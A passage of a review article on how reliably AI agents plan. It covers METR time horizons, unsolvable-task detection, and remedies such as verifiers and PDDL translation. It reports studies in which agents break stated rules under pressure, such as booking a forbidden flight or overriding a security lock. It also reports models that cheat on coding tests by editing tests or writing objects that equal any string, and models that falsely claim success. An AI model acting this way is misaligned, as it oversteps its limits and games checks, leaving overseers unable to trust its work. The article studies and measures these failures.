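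Agents show a similar gap in software work. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark in which agents join a simulated company. They receive 101 assignments and must gather requirements from 26 simulated colleagues, who sometimes contradict each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check whether code changes work, but each completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

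### METR's time horizons

METR's results give a much more favourable impression of long tasks. By 2026, the best models had 50% time horizons above 16 hours of skilled human work. METR calculates a horizon in four steps:

1. It assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimates the time for some tasks without reliable human results.
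3. It runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs that earned a good score through a trick that defeats the purpose of the task, and correct the scores.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the time. If $t$ is the time a human needs and $h$ is the 50% horizon, it has the form

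$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Solving for 80% success gives a horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes for 50% and 15 minutes for 80% imply that $\beta$ was about 1. On the same curve, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

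#### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, say that horizons rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than 16 hours in 2026.

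The intervals are so wide because the tasks have become too easy. In January, METR (2026) reported that the newest models failed relatively few tasks, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

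The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

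Multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

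#### What a long horizon doesn't mean

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't imply an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

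METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They require no knowledge of a particular company, involve no colleagues and have clear criteria for success. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic score.

This partly explains how models with horizons of many hours can fail everyday errands. A METR task specifies what counts as success, while a ShellBench task may require the agent to work out which of two contradictory emails is current and to remember an obligation that the request doesn't mention. How long a task takes a person also doesn't measure how much planning it needs. A task might take all day because it requires rare knowledge, even if the sequence of steps is obvious.

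### How much of this is bad planning?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. This suggests a planning problem, but an agent can also fail at a long sequence by losing track of a good plan.

Different kinds of error can produce the same actions in an agent's log. Suppose an agent drives the truck to London and then tries to load the package in Paris. It may have planned the steps in the wrong order, which is a planning error. It may instead have forgotten that it had already driven (a memory error), misread the result of a call (a perception error), or named the wrong city when calling the tool (a tool-use error).

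To avoid guessing at causes, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use a program that records only how each attempt ended, which means whether the agent tried something impossible, stopped short of the goal, ran out of calls or wrongly declared the task unsolvable. This sorting is reproducible, but it shows only where an attempt failed, not why.

The cause of failure is easier to infer in offline tests, where a model writes its plan in advance and has no tools to misuse or results to misread. Of the failing plans for solvable tasks, 89% contained an impossible action. Such actions are planning errors, at least if planning includes keeping track of the state while writing the plan.

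Comparing the same model online and offline gives a rough estimate of the share of an agent's failures that are due to planning. GPT-4o failed on 24 of the 40 solvable tasks as a ReAct agent, but on only nine when it reasoned step by step and wrote a plan in advance. So at least 15 of the agent's 24 failures were on tasks for which the same model had written a valid plan. Whether these count as planning failures depends on whether "planning" refers to the model's ability or the agent's behavior. The model was able to find a plan, but one could still say that an agent that can plan ahead and doesn't has planned badly.

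Realistic tests rarely allow even this comparison. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues mention the Agent Planning Benchmark, a large test that separates planning failures from execution failures. But it has no formal model that a program could use to check each action, so its classification of failures is harder to verify than theirs. In ShellBench, a person and a language model disagreed about one in ten simple true-or-false criteria, and they would probably disagree more often about why an agent went wrong.

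In one ShellBench task, the agent has to use conflicting records to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. Koc and colleagues report that 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, which is the part that takes planning. Only 220 attempts passed, and another 518 chose the right restaurant but failed solely because the answer didn't name the files that supported it.

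In the other task, the agent proposes a plan that has to allow for picking a child up from school, and 646 of 846 attempts did not. That looks much more like bad planning, although the agent may never have opened the file that mentioned the pickup, and the published counts don't show which explanation is right. Because two tasks in the same test gave such different results, an overall percentage for planning failures would mostly reflect which tasks the researchers had chosen.

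## What systems do when no acceptable plan exists

A system that always returns a plan can score perfectly on a test built only from solvable tasks, because it never has to check whether a plan exists. Real requests aren't guaranteed to have one, and an agent that can't recognize an unachievable goal may waste money pursuing it, plan around a flight that doesn't exist, or break a rule to achieve it.

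Two rates are needed to measure how well a system recognizes unsolvable tasks. The detection rate is the share of unsolvable tasks that it declares unsolvable, and the false abstention rate is the share of solvable tasks that it declares unsolvable. Both are needed because a program could achieve a perfect detection rate by declaring every task unsolvable, or avoid false abstentions by never declaring one unsolvable.

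### Unsolvable formal tasks

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* tested o1-preview in 2024 on 100 unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. The researchers took tasks from PlanBench and added one requirement to each goal to make it impossible to satisfy. Any consistent arrangement of blocks is reachable in Blocksworld, so the goal itself had to be contradictory. For example, it might require one block to rest on two others.

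| What o1-preview did | Meaningful names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Declared an unsolvable task unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Returned an empty plan without explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Wrote a full plan for an unsolvable task | 54% | 79% |
| Declared a solvable task unsolvable (of 600) | 0% | 11.5% |

The researchers counted empty plans as failures, because an empty plan is correct only if the goal is already met. A lenient grader might count them as refusals, which would raise the first detection rate to 46%.

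On the tasks with random strings, the model's claims that a task was unsolvable were a poor guide to whether it could be solved. It called 16 unsolvable tasks and 69 solvable ones unsolvable, so it was right only 19% of the time. Earlier models almost never called a task unsolvable.

The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found a lower detection rate. The older models it tested identified an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) and wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable in 1 of 1,440 attempts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for 27 of the 32 detections.

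The 8.9% offline detection rate overstates performance on most tasks, because 13 of the 22 detections came from one task in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. On the other nine tasks, the rate was about 4%. The gripper task was probably easier because the robot is stuck from the start, whereas a missing truck matters only when the package reaches the last city.

Being able to inspect the world didn't help the online agents either. They recognised that a task was unsolvable in ten of 120 attempts, and about nine in ten of their misses ended with an impossible action. The design that added a second model call to review each action recognised no unsolvable tasks in 40 attempts.

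### Why agents did so much better on impossible trips

The results for TREK are very different. Its 267 impossible trips are split equally among three causes: a named hotel, attraction or type of car doesn't exist, a required direct flight doesn't exist, or the budget is too small. A refusal counts only if the agent gives the right reason. Qi and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of these trips, and the median agent 84.3%.

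The last column below is calculated from the published error rates. It includes feasible trips for which the agent never submitted an answer, so it is an upper limit on false abstention.

| Agent | Impossible trips refused for the right reason | Possible trips planned without a fault | Possible trips refused or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.0% | 46.2% | 5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93.6% | 17.1% | 7% |
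| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.0% | 4.9% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 87.3% | 6.6% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7% | 10.5% | 13% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 61.8% | 0.4% | 18% |
| Nova-Pro | 59.9% | 0.0% | 16% |
| Nova-2-Lite | 28.8% | 2.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 23.2% | 0.4% | 34% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was very good at recognising impossible trips but extremely poor at planning possible ones, so these are clearly different skills.

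Newer models explain only part of the gap between TREK and the formal tasks. Amazon released Nova-Pro in December 2024, only a few months after the version of GPT-4o used in the formal study. Nova-Pro refused 59.9% of TREK's impossible trips for the right reason, while GPT-4o recognised that a formal task was unsolvable in 14 of 90 attempts (16%). Qwen3-Next-80B is newer than both but managed only 23.2% on TREK.

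The kind of impossibility probably matters more. If no direct flight exists between two cities, a flight search returns no results, and looking up a hotel by name shows whether it exists. An agent finds these obstacles through searches it would have run anyway.

Inadequate budgets take more work to detect, because no search returns a message that the trip is too expensive. GPT-5.6 missed only eight impossible trips of any kind, so it caught at least 81 of the 89 with inadequate budgets. But agents could sort options by price and add up the cheapest ones, and the budgets were roughly 8–45% below the lowest achievable cost, which made the shortfall easier to detect.

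In Blocksworld, a model can write out an entire plan without receiving any sign that something is wrong, so it has to look for the contradiction itself. This seems to explain the difference between unsolvable formal tasks and the others. The difficulty of proving that no plan exists doesn't explain it for Blocksworld, because the contradiction is visible in the goal.

TREK's prompt also listed the three possible causes and included instructions to check whether a named place exists and to refuse only if a trip was truly impossible. Permission to refuse can't be the whole explanation, since Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also offered "UNSOLVABLE" as an answer and it was rarely chosen. But a checklist of causes helps much more than permission does. Running TREK without the list would show how much of the 97.0% depends on it. I expect lower rates in ordinary use, because people planning real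 trips don't supply such a list.

### When success requires breaking a rule

Sometimes an agent can reach its goal only by breaking a rule. To refuse, it must both notice the conflict and give up a goal it could reach. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) built 1,000 test cases around such conflicts. They adapted travel requests from TravelPlanner, tasks on simulated websites from the WebArena test, and tasks that call online services from the ToolBench test. They also wrote 50 medical cases.

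Each task set explicit limits, such as budgets, forbidden tools or safety rules, and had a low-pressure and a high-pressure version. Pressure could come from scarce time or money, tools that kept failing, or a user who stressed the stakes. In one travel case, the user had to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but the rules forbade flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After checking every train, the agent decided that the urgency justified an exception and booked a flight. Without the urgency, it checked the same trains and refused to book a flight. In a medical case, a patient was deteriorating in an isolated place, and the agent overrode a security lock because it judged that saving a life mattered more.

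These examples matter because the agent had recognised that no permitted plan existed. Its failure to refuse was therefore not a failure of detection.

Jiang and Tang measured adherence as the share of applicable constraints that an agent satisfied at each step, averaged over the task. The table gives the average share of constraints the agent violated, not the share of tasks in which it violated any.

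| Model | Constraints broken, low pressure | Constraints broken, high pressure | Relative fall in adherence | Rationalisation score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 67.8% | 24% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.2% | 67.2% | 28% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.9% | 60.3% | 8% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 53.2% | 32% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 45.5% | 23% | 4.6 |

Every model broke more constraints under pressure. Jiang and Tang also argue that advanced reasoning speeds up the decline, because capable models can construct better excuses. Their table supports this only in part. Adherence fell by the most percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but both started much higher and still broke the fewest constraints under pressure. GPT-4o's adherence fell by about the same proportion as that of Qwen3-8B, the smallest model. GPT-4o also isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense,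 and with only five models from four developers, the effect of reasoning ability can't be separated from the models' other differences.

The evidence about excuses is better, but it depends on a language model's judgement. GPT-4o read each agent's written reasoning and scored it from 0, for a firm refusal, to 5, for an explicit argument that the goal outweighed the rule. A violation caused by confusion or forgetting scored 2. GPT-4o was also one of the models being scored, and it gave itself the highest score. Three people checked a sample of 300 cases, and their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4o's 92.3% of the time. The scores are therefore reasonably trustworthy as descriptions of what the agents wrote, but they don't show whether the written excuse caused the violation, since a model can justify something it would have done anyway.

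#### Attempted remedies

Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions reduced the share of constraints that Qwen3-32B broke under high pressure from 67.2% to 59.1%. GPT-4o's share rose slightly, from 45.5% to 48.9%. Asking the agents to criticise their plans before acting barely changed how many constraints they broke, and it raised both models' rationalisation scores.

Jiang and Tang propose pressure isolation, which splits the work between two model calls. One call reduces the user's messages and the error logs to a neutral summary. The other plans from that summary alone, so it never sees the pleading or the repeated failures. Under high pressure, this cut the share of broken constraints by 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.6 for Qwen3-32B and 1.6 for GPT-4o. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between low and high pressure shrank from 13 points to under 5, but mostly because behaviour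 under low pressure got worse. In preliminary tests, checking the finished plan before execution gave a 3.2% improvement.

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, later proposed a model of why agents give in. In simplified form, the cost of an action $a$ is

$$P \cdot \Pr(\text{goal not reached} \mid a) + \lambda \cdot [a \text{ breaks a rule}],$$

where $P$ is the pressure, $\lambda$ is the penalty for breaking a rule, and the bracket equals 1 if the action breaks one and 0 otherwise. Refusing costs $P$, because the goal is certain to fail. Breaking a rule and succeeding costs $\lambda$, so it becomes the cheaper choice once $P$ exceeds $\lambda$. The conclusion follows from how they set up the formula, which they offer as a conceptual description and not as a way to calculate anything. The experimental figures they discuss match those of the earlier paper, so they don't amount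 to a second test.

### Coding tests that contradict the instructions

Programming allows a cleaner experiment that needs no judge. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were wrong. A model can pass only by disobeying these instructions, so the pass rate is the rate of what the researchers call cheating.

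Each task had two versions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects the wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results from the same input, so no program can pass both without cheating. Of the tasks, 349 came from SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software projects, and 103 came from LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained programming problems. Models could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

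GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, compared with 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because they understood the code well enough to find a shortcut.

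The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. One test required the same value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counted as equal to any string. Other programs counted how often they had been called and changed their answers accordingly.

A model that passes has broken an instruction, though not necessarily on purpose. Opus 4.1 once justified following a faulty test as a way to keep the software compatible with older code. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

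#### Instructions and a way out

Prompt wording greatly affected how often models cheated on the small problems. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Under the strict prompt, o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The same kind of change had much less effect on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

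Giving models a way to stop worked better there. In the standard set-up, a model that stopped trying still got another message about its failing tests. When models could instead end the attempt by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced success on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because models sometimes stopped when they could have solved the task.

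This helps reconcile the coding results with the formal ones. An option to refuse was little help to models that hadn't detected that a task was unsolvable, but it was a great help to GPT-5 and o3, which had seen the contradictory tests fail and had probably identified why.

Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding them cut cheating to nearly zero but made models worse at the original tasks. Letting models read but not edit the tests preserved honest performance and blocked the edits that Claude models relied on, though other ways of cheating still worked.

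#### Newer models

The ImpossibleBench rates describe models from 2025, and newer evidence comes from different tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. These figures show that a newer version can be worse, but they can't be compared with GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench, because falsely reporting success is a different failure from passing a corrupted test.

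*Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more when acting as agents also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The article treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, because a developer's priorities could produce both habits.

### What a count of completed tasks rewards

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a completed task and nothing otherwise. A system with a probability $p$ of success expects $p$ points from trying and none from refusing, so it should always try, however small $p$ is. If the benchmark deducts $c$ points for a failing plan, trying pays only when

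$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a one-point deduction for failure, refusing is the better choice when the chance of success is below 50%, and a nine-point deduction raises that threshold to 90%.

The simple count also hides rule-breaking. In Jiang and Tang's tests, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0% under pressure, but it broke far more constraints. Their measure counts both goals reached by breaking rules and justified refusals of impossible tasks as successes. In ImpossibleBench, letting models submit repeatedly raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, so a developer who saw only those results would keep the change, even though it also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

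Cheating is difficult to filter out afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for it in transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of cases on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

A result can depend mostly on what the test counts as success. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how it treated cheating, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the higher figure counts runs in which the model cheated as successes, and that METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement. The same model refused nearly every impossible trip in TREK, where refusal earned credit, but cheated often in METR's tests, where credit came from completing the task.

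If every refusal earned credit, a weak system could raise its score by declaring hard tasks impossible. To prevent this, TREK scores possible and impossible trips separately and gives credit for a refusal only when the stated reason is correct.

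## Experiments on making plans more reliable

Most methods for making language models' plans more reliable use a conventional program to check plans, search for them, or score them during training. These methods often produced large gains with models from 2023 to 2025. The few experiments with stronger models give mixed results, partly because those models already solve many of the tests without help. Changing the prompt is easier, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the gains depend on the model.

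### Generating plans and checking them

Kambhampati's group set out an approach called LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model proposes a plan, external programs check it, and the model revises it in response to their error messages. With the delivery task, the loop might run like this:

1. The model proposes driving to London, loading in Paris and unloading in London.
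2. VAL, the standard verifier, replays the plan. The drive works, but loading requires the truck to be in Paris, so VAL outputs the impossible action and its unmet precondition.
3. The surrounding program adds the plan and the error to the prompt and asks for another plan.
4. The model now loads in Paris and drives to London, but forgets to unload.
5. Every action is possible this time, but VAL reports that the plan doesn't reach the goal.
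6. The model adds the unloading, VAL accepts the plan, and the loop ends.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that the loop's soundness comes from the verifier, while its completeness depends on whether the model can generate every plan that might be needed.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured the gain with GPT-4 on 100 tasks from each of four sets, allowing up to 15 rounds. The sets were plain Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, graph colouring (linked points must get different colours) and the Game of 24 (the player combines four numbers to make 24). The table shows success rates.

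| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40% | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4 criticises and revises its own answers | 55% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| A verifier reports only that the answer is wrong | 60% | 10% | 38% | 36% |
| A verifier reports the first error | 87% | 8% | 37% | 38% |
| 15 fresh attempts, with a verifier to pick a correct one | 68% | 9% | 40% | 28% |

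Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. The results on three of the four sets fit this conclusion. In plain Blocksworld, though, feedback naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% from fresh attempts. Every method uses up to 15 model calls instead of one, and the prompts grow longer when they include earlier attempts.

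In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) compared raw error messages with messages that also gave the location of the failure, the value found there and the permitted alternatives. They tested two small models on 50 text-based games, with at most four calls per game. The fuller messages raised success by 44 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 42 for Llama-3.1-8B, and most of the gain came from the list of alternatives. In the delivery task, such a message would add that an empty truck in London can only drive back to Paris. A program that lists the possible actions does part of the planning, so the gain doesn't come only from better explanations of errors.

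*Planning in Strawberry Fields* put OpenAI's o1 models into similar loops and found that a smaller, cheaper model in a loop could match or beat a reasoning model in some domains. None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026. The guarantee would still hold for such a model because it comes from the verifier, but coverage would probably increase less because the model would fail less often on its own.

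### Can a model check its own plans?

Most everyday requests lack the formal task description that a verifier needs, so it would be useful if models could check their own plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, found that GPT-4 approved many invalid plans and that self-criticism appeared to make its planning worse.

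In the later results in the table, self-criticism lowered GPT-4's accuracy on three of the sets but raised it on plain Blocksworld. Where accuracy fell most, the main problem was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 100 of 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld and 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, so the loop often discarded a correct answer and ended with a wrong one. In plain Blocksworld, it rejected only 24 of 155 valid plans, though it also approved 64 of 345 invalid ones.

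Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They raised the success rate of Gemini 1.5 Pro on PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside checker. Feedback from a real verifier raised it only slightly further, to 91.5%. They prompted the model to go through the plan one action at a time, checking each precondition and writing out the resulting state. They then decided whether the plan was valid by a vote across five separate critiques.

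Most of the improvement depended on the step-by-step instructions. On 1,000 slightly larger tasks, self-criticism with these instructions raised success from about 56% to 79.5%, while a general request to verify the plan raised it only to 57.5%. This difference may explain some of the disagreement with the GPT-4 results, although the models also differed. The method used about six model calls per task, or 14 with voting. It helped less on a harder set of delivery tasks, where success rose from 18.9% to 32.8%.

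It is less clear whether self-criticism helps models that already reason at length. *The Horizon Gap* calls the evidence on self-correction unresolved and cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66% initial accuracy, fixed 26.8% of its errors, while a model with 94% initial accuracy fixed only 16.7%. The stronger model's errors were presumably harder to fix.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested self-correction in newer models on puzzles and exam questions, but not on formal planning. Gains were largest on a logic puzzle whose answers are easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. The Gemini Pro models gained less than two points on the exam and reasoning questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning. So the finding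 that self-criticism lowers accuracy doesn't seem to hold for these newer models, but the benefit shrinks as the first answer improves.

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem if the reviewer is weaker. On a hard mathematics test in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 scored 82.8% when feedback came from checking its answers against the correct ones, and 74.5% when it came from GPT-5 mini. Researchers can also train a network specifically to check plans. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) trained small networks on plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in some domains but fell in others as plans grew longer or involved more objects.

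### Translating the task for a classical planner

In the translation approach, the language model writes a formal description of the task and a classical planner finds the plan. LLM+P, a 2023 system, translated English requests into PDDL problem files. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) note in *PDDLCoder* that LLM+P still needed a ready-made file of action templates and a worked example. Newer systems write both the problem file and the file of action templates.

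The planner guarantees that the plan is valid for the description it receives, so errors in that description become a new source of failure. Suppose the model translates the delivery task but leaves out the precondition that the truck must be in the same city as the package when loading. The planner could then return the plan to drive to London before loading the package in Paris. VAL would approve it because it is valid for the faulty description.

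PDDLCoder is designed to catch such mistakes. The language model edits its PDDL files with the help of a syntax checker and a classical planner. A second model call compares the resulting plan with the original English. Laule and colleagues tested the system on 106 tasks in four domains, with plans of two to 557 steps, and ran the final plans in simulators that the system couldn't access.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the tasks, compared with 74.5% when the same model reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself. PDDLCoder used about 70 times as many input tokens and more than four times as many output tokens. Direct planning failed on every task with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest task in the test. Translation alone wasn't enough, since two earlier translation systems, which the researchers adapted for the comparison, solved only 45.3% and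 34.9% of the tasks with the same model.

The outcomes for four models show how often the translation was at fault.

| Model | Unusable PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed in the simulator | Plan worked | Share of plans found that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 | 27% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 | 82% |

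The last column gives the rate at which a plan suited the written description but not the real task. This rate slightly overstates how often translation was faulty, because another model call converted each plan into the simulator's format, and that conversion failed on about 2% of correct plans.

In one domain, where a robot sorts coloured rings on pegs, the models often failed to specify that the robot can't remove a ring from underneath another. Comparing the plan with the original English caught many of these errors. Without that check, DeepSeek's success rate in this domain fell from 93% to 40%, and the number of failing plans across all four domains rose from nine to 28.

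#### Stronger models

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* tested translation on four sets of PlanBench tasks. Translation raised GPT-5.4's average success rate from 28% to 97.5% but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved nearly all the tasks without it.

GPT-5.4's gain probably overstates what translation adds to a frontier model. The older and smaller GPT-5-mini did far better on the same sets without a planner, so 28% seems too low to reflect GPT-5.4's full ability. The scores are also uncertain because GPT-5-mini, rather than a verifier, judged the plans. When it judged the same results three times, the success rate on one set varied by as much as 12 points.

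Translation can also lower a model's success rate. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, it cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%, though it raised GPT-5's from 34% to 40%. *SokoBench* (2026) gave models action templates that people had written and checked, which made translation easier, but the process was still much slower than letting the model reason alone.

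How researchers divide up the translation can matter more than which model they use. In the chemistry tasks in *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026), the planner works out how to make a molecule. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 solved every task when they translated it in stages, but none when they had to translate the chemical notation directly into PDDL.

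#### When a repair changes the task

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write problem files, then gave the models the planner's error messages for up to five rounds of repairs. Most of the improvement came from training. For Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the share of readable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the repairs added 0.6 percentage points. Across four models, the repairs added between 0.6 and 7.9 points.

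With a planner's help, the trained Llama model solved 87.3% of 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks. Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% without a planner, so Jiang and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't like-for-like.

A file that the planner can solve may still describe the wrong task. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a delivery file that omits a connection between two places. The planner finds no solution, so the model adds the connection. This is the right repair if the road exists, but if the road is closed, it would make an unsolvable task solvable, and the planner would return a plan that is valid for the file but sends a truck down the closed road. All of their test tasks were solvable, so their results can't show how often this would happen.

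### Having the model write the search code

A language model can also help a planner search faster. Planners often use a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, to decide which states to explore first. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked language models to write several heuristics in Python for each domain. They tested these on training tasks and kept the best one.

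This avoids relying on the model's judgement about which actions are possible, because the search program stays sound however poor the heuristic is. A bad heuristic wastes time or memory, and at worst the planner finds no plan within its time and memory limits.

The researchers reported that the heuristics solved many more unseen tasks than asking the models for plans directly, especially with models that didn't use extended reasoning. The heuristics also solved more tasks than standard general-purpose ones, even though the researchers' search program was in slow Python and the competing planners used optimised C++. The approach also takes little compute, because the model writes code once per domain instead of reasoning about every task. But someone has to supply a correct PDDL description and some training tasks. The experiments also predate Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they don't show how much the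 method adds now that a model can rival the best planners by writing plans directly.

Models can also write a program that produces plans without search. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* describes earlier work in which GPT-4 wrote such programs for whole domains and debugged them automatically. The resulting plans may include impossible actions, so a verifier still has to check them.

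### Training on checked plans

Verifiers can supply training data as well as catch errors. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 40,000 tasks and valid plans from ten competition domains. The trained model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in those domains but for none of 500 tasks in two domains it hadn't seen.

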